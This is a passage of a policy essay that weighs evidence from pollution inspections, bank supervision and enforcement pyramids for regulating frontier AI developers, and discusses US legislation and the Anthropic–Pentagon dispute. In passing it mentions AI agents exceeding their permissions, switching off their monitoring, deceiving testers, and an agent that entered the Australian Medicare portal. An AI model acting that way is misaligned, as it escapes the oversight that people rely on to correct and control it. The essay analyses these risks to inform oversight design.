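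The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that more plants met the legal limit with extra inspections, but the increase was barely statistically significant. The inspections had no significant effect on how many plants stayed below several multiples of the limit. This is consistent with plants slightly over the limit cleaning up while the worst polluters carried on, which is a discouraging result if inspections are meant to prevent catastrophes.

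The researchers attributed this result to poor targeting. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues used the experimental data to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. They estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

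The threefold figure depends on the model's assumption that officials target inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. If some officials had other motives, such as sparing a friend's factory, the estimate could be wrong. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so although officials chose plants better than random selection would have, they did not choose well.

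Inspections may also have had little effect because the regulator so rarely followed them up. In the comparison group, it took no further action about 83 per cent of the time when it had the chance to respond to a plant. When it did act, it could be persistent. After inspecting one plant in September 2008, it ordered the plant to close the following January. The company installed new equipment, but inspectors returned twice, and in May the regulator ordered the plant to close again. The company then changed its production process, and the regulator withdrew the order in June.

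The researchers also tested a much cheaper measure in Gujarat, a letter reminding plants of their legal duties. Such reminders are the mildest form of persuasion in an enforcement pyramid. By itself, the letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

These results are a reason not to choose purely at random which of AI developers' internal-use decisions examiners check. They also suggest that officials' judgement is valuable even when their information is poor. But Gujarat's officials could use earlier pollution readings from hundreds of factories to guess which ones to inspect, and an AI regulator will at first have no such history.

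### Giving some banks more attention

Bank supervision is closer to what Wills proposes for AI, because supervisors study a bank's management as well as its compliance with rules. They also concentrate on large or troubled banks, which makes their effect hard to measure. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) gets around this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve districts, which were drawn in 1914.

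The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's office supervises the banking companies headquartered there. A medium-sized bank might therefore be among the largest in St Louis's district but unremarkable in New York's. Records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 showed that the largest banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

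Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the groups from 1991 to 2014. At the banks with more supervision, the share of bad loans was about a quarter lower and earnings varied about 40 per cent less. These banks did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that a 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in earnings volatility, which protected a bank about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

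How the supervisors achieved this is unknown. Hirtle and colleagues raise the possibility that supervisors' attention gives a bank's own risk managers more weight in internal arguments. The study's findings are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers did not observe what happened inside the banks. If oversight had a similar effect at an AI developer, the safety staff who wanted two more weeks of tests might get them without an order from the regulator.

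There are other reasons for caution. A bank that dominates its region may have safer customers or more to lose, and matching may not have removed these differences. The difference in bad loans was only weakly statistically significant, and the results were weaker when the researchers used share prices instead of the banks' accounts. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. Every bank in the study was supervised, so the comparison shows the effect of more supervision, not the effect of supervision compared with none.

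The comparison also left out the largest banks because no similar bank received less attention. The largest bank it included had just under $100 billion in assets, less than half as much as Silicon Valley Bank had when it failed. AI developers resemble the excluded banks, since there are few developers and each would be among its regulator's top priorities.

Other studies also mostly link closer supervision to safer banks. Hirtle and colleagues cite research in which banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed, and another study in which more frequent compulsory examinations were associated with higher profits and lower loan losses. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that public enforcement actions were followed by lower risk at the banks they targeted. However, Hirtle and colleagues also note that most studies of tougher examiners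 found slower growth in lending or stricter lending standards. Supervisors may want stricter standards, but these can prevent some businesses from getting loans.

There is less evidence on public disclosure. In their review of the research on banks, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that disclosure gives investors useful information, but that its effects are hard to separate from those of changes in supervision and regulation made at the same time.

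### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to police their own compliance. An early version of this work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found that plants that made the promise went on to have fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators began to scrutinise them less. But the improvement appeared only at plants with good compliance records, and the study found no evidence that the promise made any difference at plants with poor records.

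In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) report that plants were more likely to keep a promise to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace deterrence-based enforcement.

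The result about threats may seem to contradict the enforcement pyramid, which depends on companies knowing that harsher measures will follow if they don't comply. A company that signs up under threat may want to satisfy the official who made the threat, and lose interest once that official has gone. The finding doesn't mean that penalties are useless. An expert quoted in *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine article about the research, pointed to plenty of data linking big penalties with better compliance.

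Companies chose whether to make the promise, so we can't be sure that it caused the improvement. A plant whose managers had already decided to clean up might have been more willing to sign. The difference between good and bad performers still matters for AI, because the developers that most need outside pressure may be those whose own frameworks mean least. A regulator that eased oversight whenever a company signed a voluntary code would reward some of the wrong companies.

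### Escalating penalties

The enforcement pyramid is probably the best-known part of the central-local model, but direct tests of it are rare and mostly rely on what companies and inspectors say about each other. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) used a survey of about 1,000 large companies to examine how Australia's competition and consumer regulator dealt with businesses.

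Nielsen and Parker tested a tit-for-tat version of the theory and a restorative version, in which officials treat the company with respect and try to get it to accept responsibility and repair the harm. They found little sign that officials were practising tit-for-tat. Where officials did, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed companies' behaviour in the expected way. Restorative treatment improved companies' attitudes to the regulator, but Nielsen and Parker did not find the expected effect on companies' behaviour.

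This is weak support for a theory that has influenced regulators for decades, but it doesn't refute the theory, because a strategy that officials rarely use is hard to test. The answers came from the companies, which may have misremembered how officials treated them or exaggerated their own compliance. They may also have been reacting to the regulator's public image. Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* describes how the regulator's former chairman, Allan Fels, had used the media aggressively against businesses that broke the law, and how sharply opinion was divided about him.

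Inspectors may also find the theory difficult to apply. For *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors. Inspectors handled similar cases differently, and obstacles often kept them from using the approach they thought best. Businesses also tended to find them more coercive than the inspectors intended. An AI company's lawyers could likewise treat an examiner's friendly question as the first step towards a fine.

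The best quantitative evidence for escalation comes from American air pollution regulation. The EPA classes factories with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators and treats them more severely. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how a factory decides whether to invest in cleaner equipment when a violation now could mean harsher treatment later. They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if the EPA stopped escalating but kept total fines the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to hold damage constant without escalation.

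Those effects are large and fit the theory that a regulator can get good behaviour from mild penalties if harsher ones follow. But no factory had experienced a world without escalation, so Blundell and colleagues simulated it from a model of how factories weigh costs, and the figures are only as reliable as that model. Kang and Silveira (2018) also used simulation and reached a compatible conclusion about water pollution in California. They estimated that punishing every polluter by the same formula would increase violations, because officials could no longer use what they know about each one.

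### How strong the evidence is for each part

| Part of the model | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Lotteries in California and in a federal programme | Causal, for workplace injuries |
| Paying and assigning auditors independently | Experiment in Gujarat | Causal, but several changes were tested together |
| Officials' choice of whom to inspect | Experiment in Gujarat combined with a model | Partly causal; the threefold gain is simulated |
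| Escalating penalties | Model of American factories; surveys in Australia and the Netherlands | Large simulated gains, weak direct evidence |
| Requiring firms to plan | Comparison of American states | Suggestive of a causal effect that fades |
| Continuous supervision | Matched American banks | Suggestive, with no lottery |
| Self-policing | American plants that volunteered | Correlation |
| Automatic triggers | Losses from failed American banks | Correlation, and discouraging |
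| Internal safety committees, emergency halts and takeovers | British nuclear sites, Anthropic's models, Boeing, Rotherham | Case histories |

The evidence is strongest for the routine parts of the model and weakest for the drastic ones. This is partly unavoidable, because a regulator can randomly choose which workplaces to visit but could hardly take over companies at random. Internal safety committees would be easier to study than takeovers. If a regulator introduced them at different companies on different dates, researchers could compare how often managers skipped tests before and after.

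None of these studies tests the whole arrangement, and its parts may work differently together. Short and Toffel's results suggest that self-policing works better under close surveillance, so a law that required safety frameworks without examiners might achieve less than the figures for planning imply. The parts could also work better together than separately, since a good plan gives an examiner something definite to check.

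### Common harms and rare catastrophes

Frontier AI laws mainly address harms that are too rare to count, unlike injuries, toxic releases and bad loans. This rarity limits what anyone could learn, even from a perfect experiment.

Suppose that each of seven developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that good oversight halves that chance. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only about twice as likely with the oversight (about 50 per cent) as without it (about 24 per cent). To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need records of roughly 4,700 company-years with the oversight and as many without it. Seven companies would take more than 1,300 years to produce them.

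Researchers therefore have to study more frequent events instead. Hirtle and colleagues used bad loans because bank failures were too rare in their sample. They found that closely supervised banks were less than half as likely to have a share of bad loans in the worst 5 per cent of all results. These banks' advantage was larger when the whole industry was doing badly, which is when failures do most harm. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring protection against disaster, but results in the worst 5 per cent are much more common than disasters.

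A substitute measure can also mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, later found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can get better at preventing falls while neglecting the risk of an explosion. An AI developer might likewise reduce how often its agents exceed their permissions in small ways without learning whether a model would deceive its testers when the stakes were high.

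Studying small failures in place of large ones is more useful when the small failure is a step toward the large one, such as skipping a dangerous-capability test or failing to notice that an agent has switched off its monitoring. A regulator could study these steps with a lottery of its own. It might tell a randomly chosen half of a developer's teams that examiners would review their next decision on internal use in full, tell the other teams nothing, and later check both groups' records for skipped tests. Teams in the same company would talk to each other, which would blur the difference between the groups. The regulator should keep the most dangerous models out of the lottery and examine every one of them.

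## Where the model strains when the firms are AI developers

The studies of factories, banks and workplaces cover industries where a regulator could watch a company fail, respond, and check whether the company improved. An AI developer's first failure might be too large to recover from, or the technology might change before anyone responds.

### Irreversible harm

A regulator using an enforcement pyramid responds to failures by escalating one step at a time. This assumes that the early failures are survivable, and nobody knows whether early AI failures would be.

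The FRONTIER Act's standard for safeguards does not fully account for losses from which a society might not recover. Under the July text, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. This calculation is reasonable for small risks that a society takes thousands of times, because the gains offset the losses, but much less so for a loss that might leave nobody able to try again.

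ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the developer would do this calculation itself, despite its strong incentive to release the model. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the model could already be in use by then.

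One response is to apply strict oversight to some decisions from the start, however well the company has behaved. Officials might require a developer to get their consent before it publishes a model's weights, begins internal use of a model far more capable than any before it, or lets a model train its successor without a person approving each stage.

A consent rule works best for publishing weights, because the decision has a clear date and a month's delay does comparatively little harm. It works less well for internal use. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal ran on a prototype still in training, so a consent rule for internal use might have applied too late. Officials could require consent before training starts, but they would then have no finished model to test. They could judge only the company's precautions, much as Britain's nuclear regulator judges an organisation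 before it has a plant.

The reply also depends on what happens if officials run out of time. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the government would test every frontier model before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would in effect approve models by missing the deadline. Such a deadline is a fair protection against slow officials when a company can reverse its decision, but when it can't, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, and the company should be able to ask a court to make the agency decide.

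### Speed

If a developer contests everything and each of four steps on the ladder takes 90 days, the process takes almost a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) both estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, there would be about three doublings during the process. If the developer's best model could do a two-day job at the first warning, its successor might do a sixteen-day job by the time officials reached the top of the ladder, and the model in the original case might no longer be in use.

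These estimates are uncertain. METR, which devised the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. But even if the doubling time were eight months, task length would nearly triple during the procedure.

Writing the rules takes time too. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write three sets of regulations. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would nearly triple in that time. The bill would also let officials raise the computing threshold that brings a developer under the law, but not lower it. If better methods produced an equally dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Khan notes that public consultation slows changes to binding rules but also makes it harder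 for companies to shape them in private, so simply removing it would be a mistake.

A better response is to tie some triggers for closer oversight to a model's capability. For example, if a model could complete a week's worth of programming without help, shorter deadlines might apply automatically, and the company might need officials' consent before acting on decisions about that model. Capability scores should not decide a company's general level of oversight, but they are a better guide to how much damage one careless decision could do.

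Khan observes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so a trigger tied to either could be hard to enforce. The law could presume that a model has a listed capability unless the developer's tests rule it out. A company with weak tests would then face more restrictions, whereas weak tests usually help a company avoid them. But harmless models would sometimes face restrictions because nobody could prove them harmless.

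Officials can also save time by aiming corrective orders at the company's procedures, such as how it tests models. These orders still apply when the company replaces a model, while an order to repair that model would lapse in practice.

### Expertise and capture

A regulator that keeps updating its standards must keep asking others what they should be. Khan warns that such a body is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it". In AI that party is usually the developer. A few firms hold most of the knowledge of how frontier models behave, and they can outbid the government for people who have it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing centre would even develop its methods with the companies it tests.

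The FRONTIER Act shows how easily legislators can neglect this problem. A single line in its definitions section creates the office that would run almost the entire law. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the private verifiers, receive incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Yet the July text authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

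An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. It would have given much of this work to the existing federal testing centre, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and let the centre pay experts above the normal government scale. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year including overheads, the annual $100 million would pay for about 200. Trahan may restore some of these provisions in her rewrite.

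Even if nobody took a bribe, an office without such people would probably accept whatever frameworks the companies sent and rely on verifiers the companies paid.

The small number of companies makes the problem easier to solve. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment market built from scratch. The regulator needs enough staff who can recognise a weak test, but it doesn't need to employ the people who invent new models. It also has some knowledge the companies lack, such as classified intelligence about weapons and foreign spies, although Khan cautions that there are no usable arrangements yet for applying it in model tests.

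An examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient this year, but a long ban on such moves would put off good applicants. The agency could instead impose a shorter ban and pay former examiners while it lasts. If 30 of 200 examiners left each year and each received $300,000 during the ban, this would cost $9 million a year, which is small compared with the harm a captured regulator could do.

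### Governments that need the developer

A government that uses a developer's models disrupts its own work when it halts them. An official who wants to switch off a dangerous model may face objections from intelligence analysts who use it every day and from businesses that have no substitute. A halt will hurt more users the longer a model has been in use. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when the June export controls forced it offline, and the law firm Steptoe, in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, was already advising firms not to let anything critical depend on one model.

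So far, American officials have been willing to confront a company whose models they used. Their dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use its power as a customer to punish a developer for a safety decision.

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using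 Anthropic's products.

Hegseth issued the designation under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a Californian judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and interpreted ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

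That fear is a fair reason to buy from another company. The designation went further, because it also affected the Pentagon's contractors. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers would avoid adopting safeguards if the Pentagon could penalize them this way for any it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

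The case is troubling for the central-local model in two ways. First, officials penalised a company for its own safety limits outside any graduated scheme, and the company had no defect to fix because the officials objected to the safeguards themselves. Second, the appeals court's deference suggests that judges may be a weaker check on a politically motivated halt than the proposals for judicial review assume. The ruling concerned government purchasing, so a court might examine a halt more strictly, but Congress would be wise to specify the evidence it expects for one.

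Officials can also use their discretion to favour a company. Going easy on a donor leaves less evidence than punishing a critic does. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

The best protection against dependence is a second supplier. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, which must have made it easier to give up Anthropic's. A law could require agencies to test a backup for every critical use of AI. It could also give the power to halt models to a commission whose members the president can't easily dismiss, rather than to departments that buy the models. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can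 dismiss at will.

### Several authorities over one company

The model has one central authority, but an American AI developer may answer to several, and they disagree about who should be in charge. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, like the president. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

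Differing halt orders are fairly easy to reconcile. If California orders a model shut off and Washington allows it to stay on, the company can obey both by shutting it off in California or, if it can't separate its users, everywhere. The most cautious authority's decision then affects all users, as happened in June when an American order about foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. A company can't obey both governments when one demands what the other forbids. For instance, the European Commission might ask for test results that Washington has classified, or a state might order the shutdown of a model that the Pentagon is using in an operation.

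Federal preemption could settle some of the conflicts inside the United States. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Congress can make the federal rule a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which states may build on. The table lists the main attempts at preemption, drawing on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

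| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force to challenge them; loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the department's suit |
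| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Three-year freeze | The FRONTIER Act replaced it |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats them as preempted where they conflict with a federal scheme | Commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | House sent it to two committees |
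| November 2026 | Trahan's summary of her rewrite | Only weaker laws give way | She has not released the full text |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law without Congress, which makes the wording of a statute especially important.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws before the federal system meant to replace them was ready. ARI complained that preemption would start immediately and had no end date, although the market in private verifiers that was supposed to oversee companies would take years to develop. Even the basic federal rules would not exist for the first 180 days. Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, but the clause bars "new" obligations, so companies and states might spend those months arguing in court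 about whether existing laws survived. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute otherwise welcomed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

The clause may also have preempted less than its supporters hoped. It covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, but doesn't mention shutdown orders, so the emergency power that California's November report recommends might have survived. The bill's own emergency procedure would bind only federal officials.

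Trahan's new version would make the federal law a floor, but someone would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a state requires companies to report incidents within 48 hours, but only if someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers every loss of control. The state law has a stricter deadline but covers fewer incidents. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over such comparisons by letting states add to each federal duty without subtracting from it. Companies would then report every loss of control within 72 hours, and the ones that hurt someone within 48.

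Industry objects that a floor leaves companies with many different laws to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for a consistent national standard and says that differing state rules weigh most on small businesses. His point about small businesses is reasonable for AI law in general, but it has little force against laws that cover only a handful of very rich developers. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the four-month rate, three years would allow nine doublings.

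The midterm elections made a ceiling less likely, but they did not make any federal law certain. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. Democrats also now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, so the number of authorities will probably grow before Congress agrees on how to rank them.

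Congress also can't preempt EU or Australian law. Governments could borrow an arrangement from banking, in which an international bank's home supervisor leads and supervisors from other countries share information with it. One authority would examine the developer and pass its findings to the others, which would keep the power to restrict a model in their own territory. The others would have to trust the lead authority, and the Europeans and Australians may hesitate to rely on the US government after the June export controls and the designation of Anthropic.

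### Human judgement when AI does the research

The central-local model leaves decisions with the company because its employees know more than officials do. That reason weakens if AI systems do much of the work those employees would have learned from.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. There are good reasons to be careful with these figures, because Anthropic chose the definition of "leads" and used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure research work rather than decisions, so they don't show who decides whether a model is safe. But even if the true August figure were half as large, the change in six months would be striking.

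AI agents might write and run the two weeks of tests, then summarise the results for the risk officer who signs. Suppose they produce 400 reports and she has time to read 20 properly. If four of the 400 contain a serious warning that the summary missed, and she picks her 20 at random, she has about a 19 per cent chance of reading at least one of the four. Although she has full authority to refuse, she may sign because she never saw the warnings.

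More AI reviewers will help only if they make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers that each miss a fault 10 per cent of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss it once in ten. The danger is greater when that model also helped to design the system under review. A regulator that uses a developer's own model to check its reports could easily miss the same faults.

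Some politicians want to stop automated research. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban it altogether. Legislators would first have to define what they were banning, which is hard without an agreed measure. A ban that covered every coding assistant would be far too broad, but one that covered only research with no human involvement might not apply to a company whose employees approved everything without reading it.

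Without reading every report, people can still decide how much risk the company should accept, which results would make it stop, and whether an explanation is good enough. They are also the only ones a court can punish. But they need some evidence that didn't pass through the model whose safety is in question. A law could require a human team, or at least a different developer's model, to repeat a sample of the most important tests from the raw records. This would slow the company down, and each human check would hold up more work as the rest of the process got faster, so competition would push every developer to shorten the checks.

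Examiners would therefore have to check more than the risk officer's signature. They could ask her to explain, without help from an AI system, which results worried her most and what would have changed her mind. If she couldn't, the regulator would have good grounds to require prior consent for the next model, because nobody at the company would be exercising the judgement the law had left to it.
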